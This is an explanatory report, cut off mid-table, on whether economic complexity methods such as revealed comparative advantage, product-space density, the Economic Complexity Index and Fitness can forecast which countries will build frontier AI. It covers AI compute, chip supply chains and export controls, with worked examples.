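# Can Economic Complexity Methods Predict Which Countries Will Build Frontier AI?

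## What does it take to build frontier AI, and who can do it now?

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models at or near the best capability available at the time. In products such as ChatGPT and Claude, a single model can write software, answer scientific questions, read images and work through long tasks. Very few organisations can build such a model, and nearly all of them are in the United States or China. Which other countries might build one depends partly on how industries spread, which economists have studied with economic complexity methods since the late 2000s. These methods infer what a country knows how to do from what it already exports, patents or publishes, and use that to forecast which industries it could enter next. Economists usually apply them to traded goods such as textiles, chemicals and machinery. Whether they can help predict who will build frontier AI depends first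 on what goes into building it.

### The chain of inputs

The chain ends with the model, a file of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which software repeatedly adjusts them until the model predicts its training text well. Later rounds train it to follow instructions and complete tasks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes leading models as training on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) for more than 100 days.

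Work on this scale takes people who have done it before, and much of what they know is never published. Industry made more than 90 percent of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI tracked for 2025, and developers released 80 of the 95 without the training code. A university department that follows the literature closely therefore still lacks the full method. The United States has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, although the number moving there has fallen 89 percent since 2017. Switzerland and Singapore have the most per capita, and China leads in publications and citations. None of these measures shows how many people have run a frontier training effort, which is a far smaller group.

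Those people need compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips. The usual unit is the H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022, and analysts convert other chips into H100-equivalents. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of roughly 20 million sold worldwide by then, and that Anthropic probably had over a million. Both companies rent most of their compute from cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The five best-equipped developers, which are OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta, together probably used less than half of the world's total. A country can therefore have a lot of AI compute without anyone there using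 it to advance frontier AI.

Most of the computing power for frontier AI is in the United States and China. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a 2026 index from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts their combined share at 90 percent. That figure comes from Epoch AI's May 2025 count of large chip clusters, which gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15 percent. Germany, Japan and France, which used to lead in scientific supercomputing, had marginal shares. A newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, based on customs records, is that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Because the first method counts large clusters and the second tracks flows of chips, the drop from 90 to 82 percent is weak evidence that compute has spread.

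Smuggling makes China's share harder to estimate. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of China's total, which implies that the whole country had about 2 million H100-equivalents, not much more than OpenAI alone.

Counts of data centres are a poor substitute for these estimates because they ignore size. Stanford HAI, for example, lists 529 data centres in Germany and 449 in China. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate in *The Compute Coalition* that all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe together have less computing power than one site Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana.

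A few companies make most of the chips inside these buildings. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* describes three steps in making one: design, fabrication and packaging. American firms dominate design. Nvidia's chips account for over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. Fabrication turns a design into patterned silicon, and according to Stanford HAI, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) does this for virtually every leading AI chip. A TSMC expansion in the United States began operating in 2025. Packaging joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Three companies make nearly all of that memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

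A lack of memory or packaging can stop a newcomer just as a lack of processors can, though it gets less attention. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90 percent of the world's supply of both, by value, in 2025. Another firm with an excellent chip design and manufacturing capacity at TSMC would still have had to compete for the rest.

Chip plants depend on other companies for their tools. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial seller of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on leading chips, and American and Japanese firms supply much of the other equipment. No country has the whole supply chain within its borders. China has gone furthest towards a supply chain of its own, with Huawei designing its own AI chips, but volume is still small. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute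 as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

Frontier AI also needs a lot of electricity. AI data centres had about 29.6 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, according to Stanford HAI, close to New York state's peak demand. The wait for power matters more than its price. Using a financial model of data-centre projects, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy found that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life, more than a doubling of its electricity price would. The United States and the United Arab Emirates rank highest among the countries they compared, and Germany, with the longest waits, ranks last. Power does not look like China's main constraint. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* reports that American data centres of all kinds used 184 to 231 terawatt-hours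 in 2024 and Chinese ones 140, a much narrower gap than the one in AI chips.

All of this takes capital. The biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, or about 2 percent of US GDP, and Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy put the world total at almost $1 trillion. OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute this year. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest slightly more than that over three years, according to Brookings, another Washington think tank. Few governments, let alone private firms outside the United States and China, have ever spent this much on one technology.

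### At the frontier, or a year behind it

The United States clearly has developers at the frontier. Whether China does depends on how far behind the best models a frontier model can be. Brookings puts the top Chinese models several months or more behind the American ones. Some press reports suggest a smaller gap. The Next Web (2026) reported that in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by less than 3 percent on a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. That percentage means little because the leaderboard's scale has no natural zero. The underlying lead of 39 points corresponds to winning roughly 56 votes in 100, and users' votes on chat answers are an imprecise measure of how well models do the hardest work they are capable of. Only the United States qualifies today under a strict definition of "frontier", but China also qualifies if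 the definition allows a lag of a year.

The list grows quickly if we allow a longer lag, because reproducing an older level of capability is a different and much cheaper task. A South Korean consortium led by SK Telecom trained a model with 519 billion parameters (weights) from scratch in about 73 days. According to CNAS's index, it used at most 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips, which match the H100 in raw processing speed. That is around a thousandth of OpenAI's stock at the end of 2025. The comparison is inexact because OpenAI's total also covers research and serving customers, but the difference in scale is clear. CNAS knows of 21 government-backed projects that train such sub-frontier models from scratch, and estimates that only a handful of countries could build competitive frontier models.

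The computing power needed to reach the frontier also keeps growing. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. OpenAI's own computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025. If a country took three years to acquire the same chips that the leading developer has today, it would still be well short of the frontier.

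### Making, hosting and using

A country can also use a frontier model, or host the machines that run it, without having built it. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) describes an example. The chips in such a data centre are American designs, most likely with Taiwanese processors and Korean memory, and the model is Chinese. The host country may have made neither, and the users can be anywhere with an internet connection.

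Most national AI efforts aim to use AI or gain partial control over it, not to build frontier models. Governments commonly take an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published, and adapt it to local languages and needs at a small fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that for countries away from the frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than making it at home. That may well be sound policy, but it does not increase the number of countries able to build frontier AI. Here, capability diffusion means only the spread between countries of the ability to make a technology, not the ability to buy or use it.

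A country's place in the AI supply chain depends on whether we count what its firms supply or what is produced on its territory. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the supply chain into 137 elements across 14 layers and record both measures for 47 countries and territories. Swiss firms supply nine of the elements, but production in Switzerland covers only one. Vietnamese firms supply one, while plants in Vietnam supply four, including chip assembly and testing. This difference matters for any method based on trade records, because export statistics cover goods that leave a territory, regardless of who owns the factory. They would include the output of Vietnam's assembly plants but miss most of what Swiss firms do abroad.

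### The idea to be tested

Economic complexity methods use what a country makes now to predict what it could make next. Making anything complicated takes many separate capabilities, such as particular kinds of engineers, specialised suppliers, testing laboratories and managers who have run a similar plant. Most of these are hard to observe directly and slow to import, but products that need similar capabilities tend to be made in the same countries. A country's current products are therefore a clue to the capabilities it has, and the new products it is most likely to make are those that need few others. For example, a country that exports car parts can probably learn to make pumps, but those exports are weaker evidence that it could make jet engines.

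Applied to AI, economic complexity methods would use a country's current output of chips, instruments, servers, patents or research papers to estimate how close it is to making frontier models or their main inputs. Supplying an industry is evidently different from being able to enter it, and a forecasting method has to account for the difference. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands make some of the hardest-to-produce hardware in the AI supply chain, but none of them has a frontier developer. The United States leads in models but buys most of its leading chips from a Taiwanese manufacturer.

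Such forecasts are useful to governments that set export controls, which are legal limits on selling or transferring goods, software or know-how to named countries, firms or uses. For instance, Tavenner recounts in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. A control works only until the target can make the product itself or get it from somebody else. If the target was about to make the product anyway, the controlling country gives up sales for a short delay. If the target is decades away, the delay may be long, unless a third country learns to make the product first and is willing to sell it. Officials deciding on a control would like to know when the target and any third country will be able to make the product, but at present they mostly guess.

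### What a usable forecast must state

A specific forecast would help that official more than a list of "promising" countries. An invented example is a 4 percent chance that, by the end of 2031, a company headquartered in Japan will have trained from scratch a model no more than six months behind the best then available. The forecast may be bad, but anyone can check the outcome in 2032, and comparing a set of such forecasts with what happened would show whether 4 percent was about right.

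The outcome has to be specific enough that two people would agree on whether it had occurred. The Japanese example specifies where the company is headquartered, how it builds the model and how long a lag is allowed. If the definition required only that the model be trained on Japanese territory, an American company using a Japanese data centre would count. Allowing a lag of two years instead of six months would make the event much more likely. Fabricating leading AI chips and training large numbers of skilled researchers would each need a separate forecast, since different countries are closest to each.

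A forecast also needs a time horizon. A new chip plant takes years to build and longer to run well, while the leading AI models are only months ahead of those that follow, so a ten-year forecast that suits chipmaking may be useless for models. A government that expects to revise its controls every year or two also gains little from a forecast that doesn't say when a country will catch up.

Forecasts of which countries will build frontier AI need to include probabilities, not just rankings. A ranking doesn't show whether the top country has a 60 percent chance or a 2 percent chance, and those call for different policies. Entry to the frontier is also so rare that a forecaster who answered "no" for every country every year would almost always be right, but would miss every new entrant.

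Finally, a forecaster must specify which countries are "at risk", a term borrowed from epidemiology that here means countries that have not yet reached the outcome but conceivably could within the period. This choice can greatly change the estimated rate. If three new countries reach the frontier in a decade, the rate is under 2 percent among some 190 states, but 10 percent among the 30 or so with large power grids and strong engineering schools.

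## How do the methods turn trade data into a forecast?

Economic complexity methods start with a table of exports, with a row for each country, a column for each product and a year's export value in each cell. Customs offices record goods under standard codes, so the figures are roughly comparable between countries, and the most detailed tables in common use have about 5,000 products. An analyst uses the table to work out what each country specialises in, measure which products tend to be exported by the same countries, and score how close each country is to products it doesn't yet export. To turn these scores into the probability that a country will export a product by a given date, the analyst checks how often countries with similar scores went on to export it.

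### From export values to ones and zeros

Export values on their own mostly show size. China exports more of most things than Uruguay does, and the world buys far more cars than potato flour. Economists remove both effects with revealed comparative advantage (RCA), in a form that Béla Balassa proposed in 1965:

$$RCA_{cp} = \frac{x_{cp} \,/\, \sum_{p'} x_{cp'}}{\sum_{c'} x_{c'p} \,/\, \sum_{c'}\sum_{p'} x_{c'p'}}$$

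Here $x_{cp}$ is the value of country $c$'s exports of product $p$. The top of the fraction is the product's share of the country's exports, and the bottom is its share of world exports. *The Atlas of Economic Complexity*, by Hausmann, Hidalgo and colleagues, uses Brazilian soybeans as an example. Soybeans made up 7.8 percent of Brazil's exports in 2010 but only 0.35 percent of world trade, so Brazil's RCA was about 22. A country counts as specialised in a product if its RCA is above 1. The ratio ignores how large an exporter is, which is a drawback for an industry that needs as much capital as frontier AI.

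The next step turns each RCA into a yes or a no:

$$M_{cp} = 1 \text{ if } RCA_{cp} \geq 1, \qquad M_{cp} = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The cutoff discards a lot of information. Brazil's RCA of 22 and an RCA of 1.01 both become 1, while 0.99 becomes 0. *The Theory of Economic Complexity* (Hidalgo and Stojkoski, 2025) explains that RCA varies wildly for small exporters and for products with small markets, and that the cutoff removes those extremes.

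An invented world of four countries and five products is small enough to work through by hand. Its yes/no table looks like this:

| Country | Garments | Electronics | Machine tools | Chips | Aircraft | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| U | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Ubiquity | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | |

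A country's diversity, $k_c$, is the number of products in which it specialises. A product's ubiquity, $k_p$, is the number of countries that specialise in it.

Unlike this table, real ones come from customs records, which leave out services and goods made for the home market. They therefore include a chip plant's exports but not a frontier model that a company sells over the internet. Customs records can also count goods that a country only re-exports as its own products.

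### How close is a country to a new product?

Countries that export one product often export certain others. Hidalgo, Klinger and colleagues (2007), in *The Product Space Conditions the Development of Nations*, turned this observation into a measure of similarity called proximity:

$$\phi_{ij} = \min\{P(i \mid j),\; P(j \mid i)\} = \frac{\sum_c M_{ci} M_{cj}}{\max(k_i, k_j)}$$

$P(i \mid j)$ is the share of countries specialised in product $j$ that also specialise in product $i$. Proximity is the smaller of $P(i \mid j)$ and $P(j \mid i)$, which equals the number of countries that specialise in both products divided by the ubiquity of the more common one. In the invented world, both chip exporters also export electronics, but only two of the three electronics exporters export chips, so the proximity of chips to electronics is 2/3. Chips have a proximity of 0 to garments, 1 to machine tools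 and 1/2 to aircraft.

Taking the smaller share prevents a product with a single exporter from looking close to everything else that country exports. U is the only aircraft exporter, so 100 percent of aircraft exporters also export chips, but one country is weak evidence that the two products are related. Taking the smaller share also discards information about which product might come first. Every aircraft exporter exports chips while only half the chip exporters export aircraft, which might suggest that countries learn to make chips first, but the proximity is 1/2 in both directions.

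Hidalgo and colleagues calculated proximities for 775 products and drew them as a network called the product space. Most pairs of products are weakly related, with 65 percent of proximities below 0.2. Metal products, machinery and chemicals form a dense core. Farm goods, fish and minerals lie towards the edge, and garments and electronics have clusters of their own.

To score a country's closeness to a product, they then calculated relatedness density:

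$$\omega_{cp} = \frac{\sum_{p' \neq p} M_{cp'}\, \phi_{pp'}}{\sum_{p' \neq p} \phi_{pp'}}$$

The bottom adds up the product's proximities to all other products, and the top adds up only those in which the country already specialises. Q specialises in garments and electronics, so its density for chips is

$$\omega_{Q,\text{chips}} = \frac{0 + \tfrac{2}{3}}{0 + \tfrac{2}{3} + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}} \approx 0.31$$

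P makes only garments, which have no link to chips, so its density is 0. Going by density, Q is more likely to be the next chip exporter.

The numbers in the aircraft column are easy to misread. Aircraft have proximities of 1/3 to electronics, 1/2 to machine tools, 1/2 to chips and 0 to garments. R specialises in every product with a link to aircraft, so its density for aircraft is 1.0. Density is the share of a product's neighbourhood that a country already occupies, so a density of 1.0 doesn't mean R is certain, or even likely, to start building aircraft. The formula doesn't include how often countries in R's position have gone on to build aircraft, or how long they took.

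R's density for garments is also 1.0, because the only product linked to garments is electronics, at a proximity of 1/3. Dividing by the total cancels out the weakness of that link, so a chipmaking country appears as close to making garments as to making aircraft. *Across Time and (Product) Space* (Huang and Chen, 2025) divides by the country's diversity instead, which would give R a density of 0.44 for aircraft and 0.11 for garments. Densities from different papers are therefore not always comparable, even when the papers use the same name and data.

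Hidalgo and colleagues tested whether density predicted which products countries would specialise in next. They took products that a country exported with an RCA below 0.5 in 1990 and checked whether it had specialised in them by 1995. For 79 percent of products, average density was higher in the countries that had specialised than in those that had not. The chance that a country would specialise in a product within five years was almost zero when the nearest product in which it already specialised was at a proximity of 0.1, but still only about 15 percent at a proximity of 0.8.

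They also simulated several rounds of moves. In each round, a country entered every product whose proximity to one it already had was above a chosen threshold. With the threshold at 0.6, South Korea filled the core after four rounds, while Chile spread very slowly. At 0.65, Chile could not enter any new products. The outcome depends heavily on the threshold, and a round has no fixed length in years, so the simulation shows which paths a country could take but not how long they would take.

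### Scoring whole countries and whole products

Density compares one country with one product. Two related indices instead put all countries on one scale and all products on another. They grew out of *The Building Blocks of Economic Complexity* (Hidalgo and Hausmann, 2009), which starts with diversity and ubiquity and observes that neither is enough alone. Malaysia and Pakistan had the same diversity, with 104 specialised products each, but Malaysia's products had 18 specialised exporters on average and Pakistan's had 27.5. Ubiquity can mislead too. Few countries export raw diamonds, but the *Atlas* attributes this to geology, and exporters such as Botswana and Sierra Leone export little else.

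Hidalgo and Hausmann therefore used each measure to correct the other, over and over, in a procedure they called the Method of Reflections:

$$a_c^{(n)} = \sum_p \frac{M_{cp}}{k_c}\, b_p^{(n-1)}, \qquad b_p^{(n)} = \sum_c \frac{M_{cp}}{k_p}\, a_c^{(n-1)}$$

Here $a_c^{(n)}$ is a country's score after $n$ rounds and $b_p^{(n)}$ is a product's. The starting values, $a_c^{(0)}$ and $b_p^{(0)}$, are diversity and ubiquity. In each round, a country's new score is the average of its products' previous scores, and a product's new score is the average of its exporters' previous scores. Economists now usually skip the rounds and define the end point directly. A country's Economic Complexity Index (ECI) is the average Product Complexity Index (PCI) of the products in which it specialises, and a product's PCI is the average ECI of the countries that specialise in it:

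$$ECI_c = \frac{1}{k_c} \sum_p M_{cp}\, PCI_p, \qquad PCI_p = \frac{1}{k_p} \sum_c M_{cp}\, ECI_c$$

The definition looks circular, but it has a solution. Substituting the second equation into the first leaves an equation in countries alone:

$$ECI_c = \sum_{c'} \tilde{M}_{cc'}\, ECI_{c'}, \qquad \tilde{M}_{cc'} = \frac{1}{k_c} \sum_p \frac{M_{cp} M_{c'p}}{k_p}$$

Each entry of the matrix $\tilde{M}$ measures how much two countries' specialisations overlap, with rare products counting for more. The countries' scores come from an eigenvector of this matrix, which is a list of numbers that keeps its proportions when the matrix multiplies it. The factor by which the list grows or shrinks is its eigenvalue. Equal scores always form an eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, 1, because averaging leaves them unchanged, but they can't be used to rank countries. Economists therefore use the eigenvector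 with the next-largest eigenvalue, which is the pattern of differences between countries that fades most slowly under repeated averaging. It satisfies the averaging equations only up to a constant factor, but that doesn't affect the ranking.

For the invented world, with countries in the order P, Q, R, U, the matrix is

$$\tilde{M} = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/4 & 5/12 & 1/6 & 1/6 \\ 0 & 1/9 & 4/9 & 4/9 \\ 0 & 1/12 & 1/3 & 7/12 \end{pmatrix}$$

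The matrix's second-largest eigenvalue is about 0.74. If U's score is set at 1, the other countries' scores are 0.88 for R, −1.63 for Q and −3.38 for P. Averaging the scores of each product's exporters gives 1.00 for aircraft, 0.94 for chips and machine tools, 0.08 for electronics and −2.51 for garments. Published indices rescale such scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. R and U score almost the same even though only U makes aircraft, because adding one sophisticated product hardly changes a country's average.

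For years it was unclear what the ECI measures. *Interpreting economic complexity* (Mealy, Farmer and Teytelboym, 2019) showed that it is equivalent to a standard technique for dividing a network into two groups whose members resemble each other, so countries with similar exports get similar scores. The mathematics doesn't determine which end of the scale is the top, because reversing every sign gives an equally valid solution. The paper also stresses that the ECI is orthogonal to diversity, which means that multiplying each country's score by its diversity and adding up the results gives zero. Orthogonal measures can still be related. For the four invented countries, the ECI and diversity are orthogonal but give the same ranking.

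In the 2024 rankings that Chacua and Hartog (2026) reproduce in *Complexity*, Japan, Switzerland, Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore have the highest ECIs. Photographic plates and film have the highest PCI and cocoa beans the lowest. Film ranks first because the few countries that still specialise in it have sophisticated exports in general. The PCI measures only this, so film can rank first even though it is hardly at the technological frontier.

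The ECI's best-known use is forecasting income growth. It is less useful for forecasting a single industry, because one number per country can't show whether that country is closer to chips or to pharmaceuticals. It does carry some information about the kind of product a country will export next. Hidalgo and Hausmann found that a country's diversity and the average ubiquity of its exports in 1992 predicted how ubiquitous its new exports would be by 2000. Governments tend to combine two other measures, using density to judge which products are feasible and the PCI to judge which are worth having.

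### A rival score: Fitness and Complexity

A group of physicists in Italy objected to the averaging. Cristelli, Gabrielli and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring the Intangibles*, argued that rich countries export nearly everything, simple goods included, so the fact that a rich country exports a product reveals little about how hard it is to make. If a poor country can export it, on the other hand, it is probably easy. They also thought that a country deserved credit for every product it could make, which an average does not give. Their alternative scores countries by Fitness, $F$, and products by Complexity, $Q$, in repeated rounds:

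$$\tilde{F}_c^{(n)} = \sum_p M_{cp}\, Q_p^{(n-1)}, \qquad \tilde{Q}_p^{(n)} = \frac{1}{\sum_c M_{cp} / F_c^{(n-1)}}$$

$$F_c^{(n)} = \frac{\tilde{F}_c^{(n)}}{\langle \tilde{F}^{(n)} \rangle_c}, \qquad Q_p^{(n)} = \frac{\tilde{Q}_p^{(n)}}{\langle \tilde{Q}^{(n)} \rangle_p}$$

A country's Fitness is the sum of the Complexities of its products. A product's Complexity is 1 divided by the sum of its exporters' inverse Fitnesses, so the exporters with the lowest Fitness largely determine it. *Inferring comparative advantage via entropy maximization* (2023) describes how each round of the calculation ends by dividing every score by the average, which keeps the scores from growing or shrinking without limit.

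*Enhancing countries' fitness with recommender systems on the international trade network* (2019) gives a numerical example. If a product's two exporters have Fitnesses of 10 and 15, its Complexity before rescaling is 6. If they have Fitnesses of 0.2 and 15, it is 0.197. The strong exporter makes almost no difference in the second case because a product's Complexity cannot exceed the Fitness of its weakest exporter. *The complex dynamics of products and its asymptotic properties* (2016) treats this limit as central to the method.

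Fitness separates the invented countries that the ECI left almost tied. The countries start with equal scores. After two rounds, U has a Fitness of 1.87 and R has 1.07, and the gap keeps growing over the next few rounds. This is an improvement only if making aircraft as well as chips shows that U has many more capabilities.

The dependence on weak exporters also makes data errors more harmful. If customs records credit a poor country with chips that it only re-exports, that one false entry can make chips look simple. Cristelli and colleagues recognised that errors such as a missing or fictitious trade flow could spread through the calculation, so they cleaned their data first, and they report that their results held up under substantial noise. *Measuring economic complexity of countries and products* (2015) adds an adjustable parameter that controls how much the weakest exporter counts, which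 implies that its weight in the original method is a modelling choice.

### Why exports might reveal what a country can learn

These calculations would work on any table of ones and zeros. The reason to expect them to help predict future industries is the theory that each product requires a bundle of capabilities, many of which are not traded. A shirt factory can import cloth, and with it the skill of foreign weavers, but according to the *Atlas* it also needs reliable electricity, a port, transport for its workers and people nearby who know how to run it. Much of that knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it through years of practice and can't get it from a manual.

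Hidalgo and Hausmann compare capabilities to Lego pieces. A child can build a model only with all the right pieces, and an observer who sees what many children have built can infer something about what is in each child's bucket. In symbols,

$$M_{cp} = 1 \text{ if } \sum_a \Pi_{pa} C_{ca} = \sum_a \Pi_{pa}, \qquad M_{cp} = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

$\Pi_{pa}$ is 1 if product $p$ needs capability $a$, and $C_{ca}$ is 1 if country $c$ has it. The country makes the product only if it has every capability the product needs.

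This all-or-nothing rule makes a country much less likely to be able to make products that need many capabilities. Suppose a country has a 90 percent chance of possessing any given capability, independently of the others. It has a 35 percent chance of being able to make a product that needs 10 capabilities, but only about a 0.5 percent chance for one that needs 50. The rule also explains how R can have a density of 1.0 for aircraft and still not make them. R may lack one capability that aircraft need, such as experience in certifying aircraft as safe. If none of R's exports require that capability, its export data would not show that it is missing.

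Evidence for the theory is mostly indirect. Hidalgo and Hausmann used American employment data to count the occupations that go into each product, and found that more diversified countries export products that need more occupations. They had to assume that other countries make each product with the same mix of occupations as the United States. They also say that their model does not describe how countries acquire capabilities, so a forecast must also assume that countries add only a few at a time. That assumption may hold for a firm gradually entering a new market but fail for a government that pays for all the needed capabilities at once.

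Two papers from 2025 relax the all-or-nothing rule. Hidalgo and Stojkoski replace yes and no with probabilities. In their simplest version, with a single capability, a country's output of a product is

$$Y_{cp} = A\,\bigl(1 - q_p(1 - r_c)\bigr)$$

where $r_c$ is the probability that the country has the capability, $q_p$ is the probability that the product needs it, and $A$ is a constant. The bracket is the probability that the country is not missing something it needs. If $r_c$ is 0.5 and $q_p$ is 0.8, for instance, the bracket is 0.6. When they put this output through the usual steps, countries with above-average $r_c$ specialise in products with above-average $q_p$, and the ECI separates them from the rest. In simulations with many capabilities, the ECI still tracked countries' average capability level when more than half of the capabilities were random. The most diverse country need not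 come top. In one of their examples, a country of exactly average capability specialises in everything and gets an ECI of 0, in the middle of the scale.

Huang and Chen let capabilities stand in for one another. They assume that some capabilities are related, so that a country can partly make up for one it lacks with similar ones that it has:

$$Y_{cp} = \alpha \left( \frac{1}{K_p} \sum_{i=1}^{K_p} \phi(c,i)^{\rho} \right)^{\nu/\rho}$$

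$K_p$ is the number of capabilities the product needs, and $\phi(c,i)$ measures how closely the country's existing capabilities relate to the $i$th of them. The parameter $\rho$ sets how easily capabilities substitute for one another, $\nu$ sets the returns to scale, and $\alpha$ is overall productivity. For example, suppose a product needs two capabilities, the country is at 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other, and $\alpha$ and $\nu$ are both 1. If $\rho$ is 1, output is the average of the two levels, 0.5. As $\rho$ falls towards minus infinity, output falls towards 0.1, the level of the weaker capability. With some further simplifications, that limit is the Lego model.

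The value of $\rho$ matters for export controls, which usually deny a country a few specific inputs. One missing input can hold up a whole industry if capabilities substitute poorly, but if they substitute well, the country may be able to produce without it, though less efficiently. When Huang and Chen fitted their model to exports in 2005, countries with a higher ECI tended to have a higher $\rho$, which suggests that sophisticated economies are better at working around gaps. But the evidence is thin. Compared with a guess that spread each country's exports evenly, the model reduced a standard measure of error by only about 17 percent on average. Huang and Chen also offer the model as an explanation of what the ECI measures, not as a forecasting tool.

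### From scores to probabilities

A forecaster still has to define the event. Most of this literature forecasts activation, in which a country becomes a specialised exporter of a product it had hardly exported before. Studies differ on how low the country's RCA in that product must start. Hidalgo and colleagues required an RCA below 0.5, and Hidalgo and Hausmann one below 0.1. *Which products activate a product?* (Fessina, Albora and colleagues, 2022) required an RCA below 0.25 in every year from 1996 to 2013, followed by at least 1 in 2018. A stricter starting point excludes countries whose RCA fluctuates around the threshold for specialisation, but leaves fewer events to learn from.

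One way to turn a score into a probability is to fit a curve to past cases. Fessina and colleagues used logistic regression, which keeps the result between 0 and 1, and their estimates amount to

$$P(\text{activation}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,5.39 \,-\, 7.01\,RCA \,-\, 4.02\,S}}$$

where $RCA$ is the country's value in 2013 and $S$ is a density score. For a country with no exports of the product at all, a score of 0.31 gives a probability of about 1.6 percent over five years, and a score of 1.0 gives about 20 percent. Their scores rest on a different measure of similarity from proximity, so these are not forecasts for Q and R, but they show how far a density can be from the corresponding probability.

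Machine learning can estimate a probability directly from exports, without calculating density. Fessina and colleagues trained a separate random forest for each of 5,040 products. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which sorts past cases using yes/no questions, such as whether the country specialised in electrical machinery. The forest averages the trees' answers to give a number between 0 and 1. The inputs were countries' specialisations in 97 broad sectors from 1996 to 2008, and the outcomes were their exports of the target product five years later. The trained forests then used the 2013 specialisations to forecast 2018. Countries' exports change so slowly that a model can do well by identifying the country from its exports, so the researchers split the 169 countries into 13 groups and forecast each group with models trained only on the others.

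Trees can represent patterns that density cannot. *Relatedness in the Era of Machine Learning* (Tacchella, Zaccaria and colleagues, 2021) explains that density adds up links between pairs of products, so each export contributes the same amount whatever else the country makes. A tree can count electronics only if the country also makes machine tools. It can also learn that one product makes another less likely. Density can't represent this because proximities are never negative, so gaining a new specialisation never reduces a country's density for any other product. In the invented world, no garment exporter makes chips, so a tree could treat garments as a sign that a country is unlikely to make chips soon. Real economies sometimes follow this pattern. The paper shows China's RCA in clothing falling as the country moved into heavy industry.

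However, a forest of hundreds of trees is much harder to interpret than a density. Fessina and colleagues partly explain the forecasts for a product by measuring how much each sector improves them and discarding sectors that do no better than chance. For example, they find that electrical machinery is important for vacuum cleaners. Unlike proximities, these links have a direction, from the sector a country has now to the product it may export later.

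The small number of countries limits every version. Tacchella and colleagues note that 5,000 products make a 5,000-by-5,000 table of similarities, which analysts must estimate from only about 170 countries, so much of the apparent structure is noise. One remedy is to use data on firms, which are far more numerous than countries and export a narrower range of goods. *Machine learning to assess relatedness* (2022) found that a model trained on firms' exports could also forecast those of countries, while a model trained on countries was useless for firms. However, firm data does not increase the number of countries that have begun exporting a product. If only a handful have, a model of that product has only a handful of successes to learn from, and frontier AI models do not have a customs code at all.

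## How well do the methods forecast new industries?

Most studies of relatedness do not test forecasts. *Product Progression* (Albora, Pietronero and colleagues, 2021) points out that researchers usually use density in a regression to explain changes that have already happened. An out-of-sample test is stricter because it compares forecasts with outcomes not used to build the model. A few groups have run such tests, with modest results. The best methods find new exports several times more often than chance would, but about 97 percent of the exports they flag don't appear within five years, and they miss more than 90 percent of the new exports that do appear.

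### Copying the past forward

Albora and colleagues trained nine machine-learning algorithms on the exports of 169 countries in 5,040 products from 1996 to 2013. They then used each country's 2013 exports to forecast what it would export in 2018, and compared the forecasts with its actual exports that year.

In one version of the task, the algorithms had to forecast every product in which a country would specialise, including those it already specialised in. Most did very well, because exports change slowly. A country that specialised in a product in 1996 had a 64 percent chance of specialising in it five years later, and a country that didn't had a 95 percent chance of still not specialising in it. Since countries specialise in about a tenth of all products, a forecast that repeated the 1996 data would have been right for about 92 percent of country-product pairs, without using any information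 about how industries spread.

The harder version covered only activations. It used the same starting point as Fessina and colleagues, an RCA below 0.25 in every year up to 2013. Of 411,991 candidate country-product pairs, 2,561 (0.6 percent) reached an RCA of 1 by 2018. The average country had about 2,400 candidate products and activated 15 of them.

This rate depends heavily on the starting point. Among all pairs with an RCA below 1 in 1996, about 4.7 percent had reached 1 five years later. The two figures cover different years, but the gap suggests that many "new" specialisations are products a country already exported in some quantity.

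### The record on new exports

The simplest forecast of activations ranks candidates by their RCA in 2013, so that a country at 0.2 comes ahead of one at zero, and uses no information about related products. Its main competitors were random forests and boosted trees, a similar method that builds trees one after another, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. For each method, Albora and colleagues chose the cutoff for flagging candidates that best balanced precision, the share of flagged candidates that activated, and recall, the share of activations that were flagged. The last row of the table shows the results of always predicting "no".

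| Method | Flagged | Came true | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | AUC | Correct in a country's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
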